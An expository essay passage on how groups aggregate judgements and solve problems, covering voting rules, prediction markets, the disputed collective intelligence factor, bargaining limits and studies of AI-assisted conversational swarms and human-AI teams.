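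### Rules that look for the informed minority

Kohli tried to improve on a majority vote by weighting each model by its accuracy, and also by using a standard statistical method that infers each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. The methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent ideal. The Colombian paper claims that no rule could recover the right answer without outside information, but its evidence is about majority voting.

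Some rules collect extra information from the members. One is the "surprisingly popular" method, which Yang and Sandberg describe. Suppose a wall by the river has a hidden crack, and the group votes on whether the wall is sound. Sixty per cent say yes. The organisers also ask everyone to predict the vote, and the average prediction is 75% yes. The method picks "no" because it got 40% of the vote when people expected 25%. The predictions lean towards yes because people who know about the crack realise that most others don't, while people who haven't heard of it expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

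The method can find the truth when most of the group is wrong, which Condorcet's majority vote cannot do. It works only if some members know the answer and know that few others do. It fails if the whole group relies on the same faulty gauge, because then there is no informed minority.

### Does diversity beat ability?

If shared errors do so much harm, a group might gain by choosing members for their differences as well as their skill. Lu Hong and Scott Page went further in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), finding that a team drawn at random from a varied pool of problem solvers did better than a team of the pool's best performers. By diversity they meant differences in how solvers represent and attack a problem, not necessarily in race, gender or age, as the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving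 tasks* explains. Page reasoned that the best solvers tend to think alike, so they get stuck in the same places.

Their evidence came from a computer simulation and a theorem. In the simulation, 2,000 positions form a ring. Each position has a value, and the aim is to find the highest. A problem solver is a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20. The solver (12, 4, 13) looks 12 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries 4, then 13, and repeats these steps until none of them leads to a higher value. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 such solvers. Team members work in relay, each starting where the last one got stuck. A team of ten randomly chosen solvers did better than a team of the ten solvers that performed best alone.

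The theorem is more general. It assumes that no solver always finds the best position, that some solver can improve on any other position, and that one solver is better than the rest. Under these assumptions, if the pool is large enough, a random team will outperform an equally large team of top performers.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is nearly empty. She illustrates the proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die. A team picked by fifty throws almost certainly includes all six. But the fifty best solvers from 10,000 throws will almost certainly be fifty copies of the same one, and in the model fifty copies do no better than one. So the theorem compares a team of all the solvers, which by assumption always succeeds, with a single solver who by assumption sometimes fails. A council hiring engineers doesn't face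 this choice, because it can't hire fifty copies of its best one.

Thompson also found a counterexample. If two positions have equal values, solvers can move back and forth between them without improving, and the whole team gets stuck. Assuming that no two positions have the same value fixes this.

Thompson also criticized the simulation. She reproduced its result but attributed it to randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve search programs. Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing two solvers' lists place by place and counting the mismatches. When Thompson built teams with the highest possible score on this measure, they did worse than the median random team. She added that the same score could be called "hostility", leading to the conclusion that team members should hate each other.

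Thompson seems to be right about the theorem, but her data suggest a reply about the simulation. She prints the ten best solvers from one run and a random team of ten. The best solvers use only 10 different step sizes, because several of them have the same numbers in a different order, while the random team uses 19 of the possible 20. A team gets stuck only where no member's step leads to a higher value. If the values are random, the probability that a position has a higher value than all the others a team can reach from it is 1/20 for the random team, which can reach 19, and 1/11 for the best team, which can reach 10. The random team can therefore get stuck at about 100 of the 2,000 positions, and the best team at about 182.

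That is a valid sense of diversity, and it explains the result. The place-by-place score doesn't measure it, because it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, so a team can get the maximum score with only ten step sizes. In *Making the Difference*, Page similarly argues that real teams of problem solvers gain because different tools can be worth more together than separately.

It is unclear whether these results carry over to real problems. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

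The panels of language models provide some evidence from outside the simulation. Li, Yu and Li took the five or seven most accurate models for each of four sets of questions and replaced one or two with less accurate models whose answers overlapped less with the rest. The models removed ranked between 1st and 6th out of 32, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panel's accuracy rose every time, but only by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The search compared thousands of panels on the same questions used to score them, so part of that gain may be luck. This result is much weaker than "diversity beats ability" but probably more useful, because it suggests checking what a strong candidate would add to a group's existing members.

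### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, members decide how much weight their own judgements carry. In the flood case, the organisers could sell a contract that pays £1 if the river passes six metres this winter and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 70p, the implied chance is roughly 70%. Someone who has seen the state of the upstream reservoir and thinks the chance is 80% expects to make 10p on each contract, so she buys, and the price rises towards her estimate.

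A prediction market rewards people for knowing something that others don't, which a vote can't do, and it pays nothing to someone who repeats what the price already reflects. That makes it one of the few aggregation rules with a built-in incentive to find independent information. The price also updates whenever somebody trades. Yang and Sandberg cite an experiment in which a market forecast rates of epidemic disease more accurately than extrapolation from past trends did, although outperforming the best epidemiologist in the market would be harder.

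In theory, an attempt to manipulate the market can make its price more accurate. A landowner who wants the flood plan dropped might sell contracts to push the price down. Informed traders can then profit by buying the underpriced contracts, and the prospect of that profit may draw more of these traders into the market. But this requires informed traders with enough money to take the other side, and in a market with a dozen participants, the landowner may be the richest.

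Yang and Sandberg list thin trading, anti-gambling laws and traders' reluctance to wait for their money among the obstacles that have held these markets back. Waiting distorts prices most for distant events. If traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract certain to pay £1 in thirty years would be worth only about 31p today, which a careless reader would take for a probability of 31%. Organisers can reduce this distortion by paying interest on the stakes, but that would not help with a catastrophe that kills the traders or destroys the currency, because nobody would collect.

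Markets also run into trouble when the forecast is supposed to guide the decision. The districts might open one market on flood damage if they build the wall and another on damage if they don't, then cancel all bets in the market whose condition isn't met. But officials may be more likely to build in a year when they have private reasons to fear a large flood. Traders would then forecast heavy damage with the wall, even if the wall reduces damage.

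Forecasting tournaments avoid the gambling laws and thin trading that hamper prediction markets. Organisers score forecasters on many questions, put the best into teams and give more weight to those with good records. Yang and Sandberg report that these methods have consistently beaten individual experts on short- and medium-term questions. However, forecasters need time to build a good record, and rare disasters give them few chances to practise.

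### When majorities contradict themselves

So far the group has had to answer one question at a time, but a decision usually rests on several linked questions. If the group takes a majority vote on each, its answers can contradict one another. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem under the name "discursive dilemma".

Suppose everyone agrees that a proposed wall will save the school this winter if and only if the river will pass six metres and the wall would hold at that height. Three members vote as follows.

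| | River will pass six metres | Wall would hold | Wall will save the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Farmer | Yes | No | No |
| Official | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A group can accept two premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them, even when each member's views are consistent. This can also happen in large groups. If a conclusion depends on three conditions and a different fifth of the population doubts each one, every condition has 80% support, but only 40% of people believe that all three hold.

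A group can avoid this problem by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion, or by voting only on the conclusion and ignoring the reasons. The choice affects how often the group is right. Suppose both premises are true and each of three members is right about each premise 70% of the time, independently. The majority is right about a given premise 78% of the time, and about both 61% of the time. A single member gets both right only 49% of the time, so a direct vote on the conclusion succeeds slightly less than half the time. With 101 members, voting on the premises is almost certain to succeed, while the direct vote succeeds only about 42% of the time because, by Condorcet's theorem, adding members makes the majority less reliable when each member is right less than half the time.

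The direct vote does better in some cases. If the river will pass six metres but the wall would not hold, the right conclusion is "no". Three members reach that conclusion 89% of the time by voting on it directly and 83% of the time by voting on the premises. Part of this advantage comes from members who reject the wall for the wrong reason. A group that has to explain its decision, or base next year's decisions on it, may not want to rely on that.

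List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no small adjustment to majority voting removes the dilemma. They considered rules that accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, treat all members alike, and decide every proposition by the same method, using only the votes on that proposition. When the propositions are linked as they are here, every such rule sometimes gives the group contradictory or incomplete judgements. Voting over preferences has a related problem, even though there may be no fact for the voters to get right.

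To stay consistent, then, a group has to give up one of these conditions. Voting on premises gives up the last one, because it treats some propositions as basic and derives the others from them. But somebody has to choose which are basic. "The wall would hold" is a premise in the table, though it could also be a conclusion drawn from separate votes on the soil, the foundations and the builder's record. Splitting it up this way can change the group's answer even if no member changes their mind.

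## Whether a group can be good at problems in general

A group that forecasts floods well may still be bad at drawing up a school budget. Psychologists have long tested whether an individual's ability carries over from one kind of task to another, and since 2010 they have tested groups in the same way.

### A general factor of group ability

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. The psychologist Charles Spearman documented this in 1904 and explained it by a general factor of intelligence, known as g. Researchers find such factors with factor analysis, which computes the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. In intelligence tests, the first factor usually accounts for 30–50% of the variation, and the next ones for much less.

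*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) applied the same analysis to groups of two to five, with 699 people in total. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours brainstorming, solving visual puzzles, making moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and typing a text together. The first factor, which the researchers called c, accounted for 43% of the variation between groups, and the second for 18%. A group's c score also predicted how well it later played checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. In the second study, of 152 groups, c accounted for 44% of the variation and predicted performance on an architectural design task, with a weaker correlation of 0.28.

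The 43% sounds larger than it is. If k tasks all correlate with one another at r, the first factor's share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The average correlation between the five tasks was 0.28, which gives about 42%, so the 43% is mostly another way of stating that correlation. Five unrelated tasks would still give 20%, or slightly more by chance in a small sample. Squaring the correlation shows that a group's score on one task typically accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores on another. That is enough to be interesting, but many groups could still be good at puzzles and bad at planning.

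Across both studies, c correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the cleverest member (0.19). Its correlation with the members' average score on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes was 0.26. Among the groups that wore recording badges, those in which a few people did most of the talking had a lower c (a correlation of −0.41). Groups with more women had a higher c, largely because the women did better on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

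*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found strong support for a general factor. This time the best predictor was how the group worked together, followed by the members' individual skill and then the make-up of the group. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) rates the collaboration process as about twice as important as individual skill. If that is right, it is encouraging for designers of collective decision systems, because they can change how members work together more easily than how clever the members are.

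### The dispute over the factor

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and concluded that the data did not support a general factor that explains much of the variation across a wide range of tasks. Some of the correlations between tasks were low or negative. They also argued that differences between individual members could create the appearance of a group ability. If one group in ten contains somebody who has stopped trying, those groups will do badly at puzzles, typing and checkers alike, so scores on the three tasks will be correlated even if groups have no general ability. Credé's broader view is that leadership, communication and decision-making skills each affect a team separately, as reported in the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017).

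In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that the critics had misread the evidence on how strongly the factor relates to each task, and that the data do not support the claim about effort and individual ability. They agreed that the measures needed improvement.

The replication record is more worrying than the statistical argument. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 19 samples and found that every attempt by Woolley and her associates to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed partly or completely. Only 7 of the 19 samples were independent. The paper by Riedl and colleagues does not settle this, because Woolley and Malone co-wrote it.

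The failures were of different kinds, however. In one independent experiment on 86 online groups, scores on the different tasks were barely correlated. Scores for running an imaginary sweet factory correlated with those on the other three tasks at 0.02, 0.01 and 0.15. By contrast, Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014), from the original team, found the general factor about equally well in online groups that only exchanged text and in groups that met in person (*Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*). In other independent experiments a general factor did appear, but the researchers attributed it to the members' IQs. *Smart groups of smart people*, a forum summary of three such experiments on 312 people, reports that individual IQ explained around 80% of group performance. That is so far from the original result that the choice of tasks must matter a great deal.

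The eyes test has problems too. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) note that many people score near the top and that the test partly measures vocabulary. Engel and colleagues were surprised that the test predicted performance equally well in groups whose members never saw each other, and took this as a sign that it measures a deeper kind of social reasoning. But vocabulary could also explain the result, since a good vocabulary would help people who work together by typing.

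Rowe and colleagues pooled the studies that tested c against a separate task and found an average correlation of 0.26. All but one of those studies came from the original team. Members' average IQ correlated at only 0.06 with performance on the same sort of task, but that figure is based on five samples, and three earlier reviews of group performance had put it at about 0.28. Most of the studies were also too small to reliably detect a correlation of 0.3, which takes about 84 groups; many had 40 or fewer.

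Some criticisms of c would apply equally to g. By one rule of thumb, a general factor should account for at least half of the variation in the tasks it is supposed to explain. Using the rule's measure, which is stricter than the one that produced the 43%, Rowe and colleagues calculated 30% for both c and an ordinary four-part intelligence test. They also found that 163 of 171 correlations between group tasks were positive, which would be odd if group ability were entirely specific to the task.

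The factor may hold for some kinds of task and not others. *High-performing teams* recounts an earlier review that found a single factor on well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, but several on ill-structured ones, which involve elements such as planning, creativity and mixed motives. Choosing a flood plan is mostly an ill-structured task. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) now favour a hierarchical model made up of collective memory, collective attention and collective reasoning. The model follows Gupta and Woolley's theory, in which members learn who knows what, direct their attention to the same priorities and stay committed to common goals. Under this model, a group could be strong in one part and weak in another.

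Groups probably differ in a fairly general ability to solve problems, at least on tasks with clear answers. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from anything beyond the abilities of their members.

### What the factor could show about superhuman ability

Even a perfectly replicated c factor would be weak evidence for a superintelligent group, because it only ranks groups against one another, as IQ ranks people. If every group in the experiments had solved half as many puzzles, all the correlations could have stayed the same. A high c score therefore doesn't show that a group beats its best member, let alone all outside experts. The groups were also small, with two to six members in the studies Rowe and colleagues reviewed, so we can infer little from the results about a system with a million members.

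Comparing groups directly with individuals is more informative. AI Impacts lists several early experiments that did this, and groups did better in most of them. In one from 1932, groups of four solved more reasoning problems than individuals did, partly because members caught one another's mistakes. But no group or individual solved the two hardest problems. In another, from 1952, groups of four were no better than pairs at a version of "twenty questions".

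Rowe and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people took an IQ test alone and researchers used the most common answer to each question as the group's answer. Individuals averaged an IQ of 122, while groups of twelve scored the equivalent of 145 without any discussion. But if individual scores have the usual standard deviation of 15 points, the best of twelve people chosen at random from this pool would score about 146 on average. On that assumption, the groups roughly matched their best members and were far from superintelligent.

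The experiments also mostly gave members a shared aim. Everyone in a group wanted to solve the puzzle, and nobody stood to lose if the group solved it. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* argues that groups have more information, memory and processing capacity than individuals, but face problems of coordination and cooperation that an individual does not. More intelligence might therefore help with some of a group's problems and barely help with others, depending on whether the obstacle is scattered information, limited computation, conflicting interests or a lack of commitment.

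### Scattered information

Sometimes a group has the information it needs to solve a problem, but that information is split among its members. Suppose three officials are comparing two flood plans. Plan B has two strengths, which all three officials know. Plan A has three, but each official knows only one, and each knows a different one. Each official counts one strength for plan A and two for plan B, so they vote unanimously for the worse plan. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Changing the voting rule won't help, because all three prefer plan B, so the officials have to find out what the others know.

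A more intelligent system could ask each official what they know that the others probably don't, notice that the answers fit together, and pass the result on. AI agents are well suited to this because they can question a thousand people at once. But they can only collect information that already exists. If nobody recorded what the embankment is made of, reasoning won't reveal it and somebody will have to drill, though intelligence can still help decide where.

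People may also keep information to themselves because sharing it would leave them worse off. In that case, the obstacle is a conflict of interests, and better questions may not be enough to overcome it.

### Computation

In other cases everyone has the facts, but working out the best answer takes too long. Suppose the districts could reinforce any of 60 sites and can't afford them all. There are 2⁶⁰ possible selections, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about 37 years. A million such computers would need only about 19 minutes. But if the list grew by 20 sites, they would need about 38 years.

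A cleverer method might avoid most of the search, but two mathematical results limit how much cleverness can help. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems, which apply to search methods that try options one at a time without repeating any. All such methods perform equally well when their results are averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the options.

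Suppose, for example, that there are three plans and each is either good or bad, which makes eight possible worlds. Any plan a searcher tries first is good in four of them. After two tries the searcher has found a good plan in six worlds, and after three tries in seven. No rule for choosing the next plan changes these numbers. If the first plan is bad, four worlds remain, and each of the other two plans is good in exactly two of them, so the first result doesn't help the searcher choose between them.

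The theorem still applies to Williams's platform, which would choose among a library of methods, because the library and the procedure for choosing from it together form a single method. No group can be better than another at every possible problem.

This matters less in practice because the theorem gives equal weight to all possible worlds, and in most of them raising a wall by one centimetre would change the flood damage to some unrelated figure. Real rivers are more regular. A 3.01-metre wall has almost the same effect as a 3-metre wall, and water flows downhill in every district. A group that learns such regularities can be much better than its rivals across all the problems it is likely to meet. That would be enough to change the world, and it is all that "general" ability can mean for people as well.

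The other limit is computational hardness. Choosing sites within a budget is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly would also give quick methods for thousands of other problems that researchers have failed to solve quickly despite decades of work. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, a collective of people and machines won't find one either.

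But hardness is about solving every case exactly. If the benefits of the sites simply add up, the districts can rank them by benefit per pound and fund them from the top until the money runs out. The result falls short of the best possible selection by less than the benefit of one site, and the ranking takes a fraction of a second. Real cases are also often easier than the worst ones. Finding the shortest tour of a set of points is also NP-hard, yet in 2006 researchers found a provably shortest tour of 85,900 points from a computer-chip problem.

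Planning is harder when sites affect one another, since a wall at one may make a wall at the next useless or essential. Simple ranking can then produce very bad plans, and good approximations are harder to guarantee. But human planners face the same difficulty with much less computing power, and a superintelligent group would only have to find far better plans than theirs, not the best possible ones. So for both information and computation, more intelligence should bring large gains, although the mathematics gives no reason to think they would be unlimited, or that they would grow exponentially with membership as Williams expects.

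### Conflicting interests

A more intelligent group can help with a conflict by finding an option nobody had thought of, such as a reservoir that keeps both districts dry. But if one of two districts has to flood, and both understand the situation perfectly, better reasoning won't make them want the same thing. They may still agree that one will accept the water in return for money.

Deals can fail when each side knows only its own interests. Suppose the town wants to buy a farmer's field to hold floodwater. The field is worth between nothing and £100,000 to each side, and each knows only its own figure. They should trade whenever the field is worth more to the town than to the farmer. But the farmer has a reason to exaggerate its value to her, and the town has a reason to understate what it would pay.

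In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can fully overcome this. Their theorem assumes that the two values are independent and that their ranges overlap, so that neither side can be sure beforehand whether a trade is worthwhile. No procedure can then have all four of these properties:

- The sale goes ahead whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
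- Neither side can gain by misreporting its value, if the other is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal has to put in money.

One procedure achieves the first three but needs outside money. The town pays what the farmer says the field is worth to her, and the farmer receives what the town says it is worth to the town. Neither can get a better price by lying, because each side's report affects whether the sale happens but not the price that side pays or receives. But if the farmer says £50,000 and the town says £80,000, the town pays £50,000, the farmer receives £80,000, and someone else has to provide the remaining £30,000. The theorem implies that every other procedure with these three properties also needs outside money on average.

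Without a subsidy, some worthwhile sales must fall through. If every value from nothing to £100,000 is equally likely, the best procedure allows the sale only when the field is worth at least £25,000 more to the town than to the farmer. About 44% of worthwhile sales then fall through, but they are the least valuable ones, so only about 16% of the possible gain is lost.

More intelligence doesn't remove this obstacle, because the theorem already assumes that both sides reason perfectly. Changing the situation can remove or reduce it. A government could pay the subsidy or force the farmer to sell. With many similar fields and many buyers, competition makes bluffing less effective, and the loss shrinks quickly. The theorem also doesn't apply if one side's value is no longer private.

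### Bargaining by personal agents

Personal agents might let people make deals on a scale they have never managed. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if rights were clear and bargaining cost nothing, people could settle harms such as smoke or noise efficiently among themselves. But bargaining takes time. Suppose a wall would cost £250,000 and bring 10,000 households £30 of benefit each, a net gain of £50,000. If every household spent an hour negotiating, and an hour is worth £15, the talks would cost £150,000, three times the gain. If agents could negotiate for 10p a household, the talks would cost £1,000.

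This could improve bargains between a few people. Neighbours' agents could arrange who runs a noisy pump and when, or trade turns at taking water from a shared channel, in thousands of cases that nobody bothers to negotiate today. Agents might also reduce the secrecy that causes deals to fail. Two agents could run inside a sealed program that reads the farmer's accounts and the town's flood estimates, outputs a price, and then deletes everything it read. The program could account for the income from a field, but much less well for how sad the farmer would be to lose it, because her accounts don't record that.

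The wall is a different kind of problem because it protects every household, including those that don't pay. An agent that reports no interest saves its owner a £25 share of the cost, and one report among 10,000 almost never decides whether the wall goes ahead. Every agent that faithfully serves its owner therefore has a reason to understate the benefit, and that reason gets stronger as the group grows. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that the chance of a group paying for such a project tends towards zero as its membership and the cost grow together, if people can opt out, there is no outside money, and some people may value the project at less than their share.

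Having more people therefore helps when they trade separate things, such as fields, and hurts when they have to share one thing, such as a wall or a stable climate. Cheap agents don't change that, and smarter ones might make it worse by being better at understating how much the people they represent value the shared thing. Societies usually solve this problem by taxing people whether or not they agree. An assembly could do the same and use agents to work out the tax, but then it would be governing its members instead of bargaining with them. A system for millions of people would probably have to do some of this.

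### Commitment

A group can also know what is best for everyone and still not do it. Suppose two towns face each other across the river. In a flood, each can open its gates and let some of the water onto its own meadows, or close them and send the water to the other town. The table shows the damage each town avoids, in millions of pounds, with the west town's figure first.

| | East opens | East closes |
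|---|---|---|
| West opens | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| West closes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

West does better by closing its gates whether East opens (5 instead of 3) or closes (1 instead of 0). East is in the same position, so both close and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both towns have the information they need, the calculation is trivial, and both can see that opening the gates is best for them together. A superintelligent adviser that served only West would recommend closing, and so would one that served only East.

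A promise to open the gates doesn't help unless there is a penalty for breaking it. A fine of more than £2 million for closing them would be enough, since closing would then be worse for a town whatever the other town did. The towns would need a court or a government that could collect the fine.

Repetition can sometimes have the same effect. Suppose each town opens its gates until the other closes, and then closes its own at every later flood. The first town to close gains £2 million once and loses £2 million at each flood after that. Opening therefore pays if the chance of another flood after each one is at least a half, since the towns can then expect at least one more on average. This works only if each town can see what the other did and neither is so short of money that it would take the £2 million now regardless.

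Intelligence can help design the fine, and AI agents could watch the gates. Software may also offer a kind of commitment that people can't easily make. If each town handed its gates to a program that the other town could read, West's program could open its gates only if East's program would do the same. This commitment would hold only if West couldn't replace or override its program on the night of the flood. A collective decision system that only gives advice can't provide such a commitment. It would need control over the gates, and the towns would have to grant it before they knew which of them would later want it back.

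## Groups of people assisted by AI

AI agents can follow many conversations at once, which should help a group whose information is scattered, though they can't make rival groups keep their promises. Rosenberg's conversational swarms use agents to follow conversations in this way. His company, Unanimous AI, sells a version called Thinkscape, and the published tests of it appear to come entirely from the company and its collaborators.

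### How a conversational swarm works

Suppose 35 residents have to choose between the three flood plans. The software splits them into seven rooms of five, since conversation works best among four to seven people, and each resident sees only the messages in their own room. An AI agent in each room reads the chat and picks out the main points and the reasons behind them. A matching program decides which other rooms to send each point to, based on what people there are discussing. The agent in the receiving room then makes the point in the first person, as if it were another resident.

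If the farmer tells room two that the ditch behind the school overflows before the river does, the relay agents can pass this on to the engineer in room five, who doesn't have to read 34 other people's messages to learn it. The agents, which add no information of their own, can also carry back her objection if she finds a flaw in the claim.

Software uses the wording of people's messages to estimate how strongly they support each plan, and updates the estimate as they talk. When time runs out, the plan with the most support becomes the group's answer. For a numerical question, the software can instead average the options, weighting each by its support.

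Rosenberg argues that this structure limits loud people, who can dominate only their own room, and stops the first idea mentioned from steering the whole group, because each room starts with its own. Both claims are plausible, and rooms that begin separately should share fewer errors at first. But when an agent makes a point in the first person, the people in the room may not know whether it came from one resident or thirty. Rosenberg says the agents adjust their wording to convey how strongly people feel, so people in one room learn the strength of opinion in another through a program's choice of words.

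The estimate of support is an aggregation rule, but unlike a vote, it depends on how software interprets what people write. A resident who writes "plan B, obviously" may count for more than one who writes "plan B, I think". This extra weight improves the answer if confident people tend to be right, and otherwise makes it worse.

### Gumballs, puzzles and football

In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023), 241 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar from a photograph. They answered once alone, in a survey, and once together, as a swarm divided into 47 rooms. Each time, they had four minutes and the same ten answer options. The average person's survey answer was off by 55%, the mean of the survey answers by 25%, and the swarm's estimate by 12%. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, was off by 42%.

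The paper reports that the swarm's advantage over the average individual was highly significant (p < 0.001), but that reflects the large number of people. All 241 looked at the same jar, so the swarm was tested only once. On another jar, the survey average might have come closer than the swarm.

*Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment with many more questions. It used Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which each question shows a visual pattern with a piece missing and offers eight pieces to fill the gap. A baseline sample of 35 people averaged 45.7% when they took the test alone. Other people, in swarms of about 35, discussed each question for up to four minutes and got 80.5% right. The researchers convert this to a group IQ of 128, taking the average individual as 100.

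The researchers add that nobody in the baseline sample did as well as the average swarm. This doesn't settle the best-member test, because they didn't compare the swarms with their own members. The average swarm scored 1.87 standard deviations above the individual average. If individual scores follow the researchers' fitted normal curve, the best of 35 people would score about 2.1 standard deviations above average, or 85%, and about a third of samples that size would contain nobody as good as the average swarm. So the swarms probably did about as well as their best members, which is impressive for people who didn't know who their best members were, but it isn't superintelligence.

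The researchers also tested whether simple pooling would have done as well. They drew people at random from the baseline sample, arranged them in six small groups, and took the most popular answer in each group and then the most popular answer across groups. This scored 64.1% on average over 10,000 repetitions. The two-stage count probably lowered the score. On a yes-or-no question, 25 voters who are each right 60% of the time reach 85% with one majority vote, but only 81% if they vote in five groups of five and then take the majority of the groups' answers.

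A bigger problem is that the simulated people never spoke, so the gap between 64.1% and 80.5% includes any effect of ordinary conversation. On the harder half of the test, individuals got 29.5% right and swarms got 70.1%. If everybody had a 29.5% chance on each of those questions, about 83% of rooms of five would contain at least one person with the right answer. The answer to a visual puzzle is often easy to check once somebody explains it, so talk within the rooms might account for most of the gain. The researchers would have needed some rooms that talked without the relay agents to find out what the agents added.

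The third task involved planning. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), groups of 25 to 30 American football fans chose a fantasy team of five players within a budget each week for 11 weeks. A fantasy team scores points for what its players do in real games. The fans first picked teams alone, then picked one together as a swarm. The swarm's teams averaged 86.8 points, compared with 77.2 for the median individual.

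A team made of the most popular choice for each position averaged only 74.2, worse than the median individual. Majority votes on linked questions have a similar problem. The favourite quarterback and the favourite receiver may be too expensive together, and the popular team exceeded the budget in two of the 11 weeks. A swarm can discuss where to spend the money before it commits, which may be its clearest advantage over a poll. The swarm also benefited from a second attempt, since its members had already thought about the same choices alone.

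On average the swarm beat 66% of the individual teams, so about a third did better in a typical week. The swarm didn't quite fail the best-member test, because fantasy football involves a lot of luck and a fan who wins one week may lose the next. A fair test would follow the same fans through the season and compare the swarm's total with the best fan's.

All but one of the people who wrote these three papers worked for Unanimous AI. Even a company that tests its own product honestly decides which tests to run and publish. No independent team appears to have repeated any of these tests.

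### Agents that contribute facts

*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version of the swarm, in which each room also has an agent that brings in outside information. A language model reads the latest messages and rates how badly the room needs a fact, for example because someone has asked a question or made a doubtful claim. If the need is urgent, the agent speaks soon. Otherwise, it waits until the others have talked for a while. It searches the web, stores what it finds and writes a short, conversational message that gives the source. If a resident says that the last big flood reached the church steps, the agent could look up whether it did.

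Rosenberg expects the agents in different rooms to find different facts, and the most useful facts to then spread. That would give the group more varied information than a single briefing paper. But agents that run on the same language model and use the same search engine may well return the same few pages, and all seven rooms would then share the same errors.

A 2024 study tested a simpler agent that only answered questions from a store of baseball statistics. Groups of 25 fans picked fantasy baseball teams for ten weeks and, on average, did better than 73% of their own members. More than four in five participants agreed that the agent's information had made their decisions stronger. Schumann and colleagues concede that the study didn't do enough to show how the agents affected accuracy.

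Their own trial has a much better design. Over five sessions, rooms of four or five baseball fans forecast 34 Major League Baseball games. For each question, half the rooms had an agent. The agents switched rooms after every question, so the same people forecast both with and without one. The trial tested the fact-finding agent alone, because the rooms were not joined into a swarm. Rooms with an agent picked the winner 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for rooms without. The agents made no reliable difference to forecasts of whether total runs would be above or below the bookmakers' figure (41.2% correct with an agent, 44.9% without).

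The result for winners is fragile. Each condition produced 58 forecasts, but these covered only about half of the 34 games, because several rooms forecast each game. When the researchers analysed both kinds of question together, the effect on winners was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.073). The bookmakers' odds implied that the rooms with agents would be right about 56% of the time. A 20-point advantage over bookmakers is unlikely to last a season, so some of the rooms' 76.4% accuracy was probably luck.

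The researchers suggest that the fans knew too little about run totals to use the facts. This explanation may be right, although they proposed it after seeing the data. In surveys afterwards, 77% of participants said their groups made smarter forecasts with the agent, even though it had no measurable effect on one of the two kinds of question. That is a reason to give little weight to the similar survey answers from 2024.

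The trial also had no condition in which an AI system forecast alone. The agents could search the whole web, and a program that read the same pages might have picked winners as well as or better than the group did.

### When people and AI beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

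The outcome depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. One experiment that illustrates this used the same set-up and equally accurate AI advice for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
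| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In over 95% of the combinations they analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. To estimate how well people did this, suppose that people's errors were independent of the AI's, and that people always gave the right answer when both had it. For the hotel reviews, exactly one of the two would then be right in about 48% of cases. To reach their overall score, people must have sided with the right one in about 60% of those cases, whereas always siding with the AI would have been right in 69%. For the birds, people must have sided with the right one in 86% of such cases, whereas always keeping their own answer would have been right in 61%.

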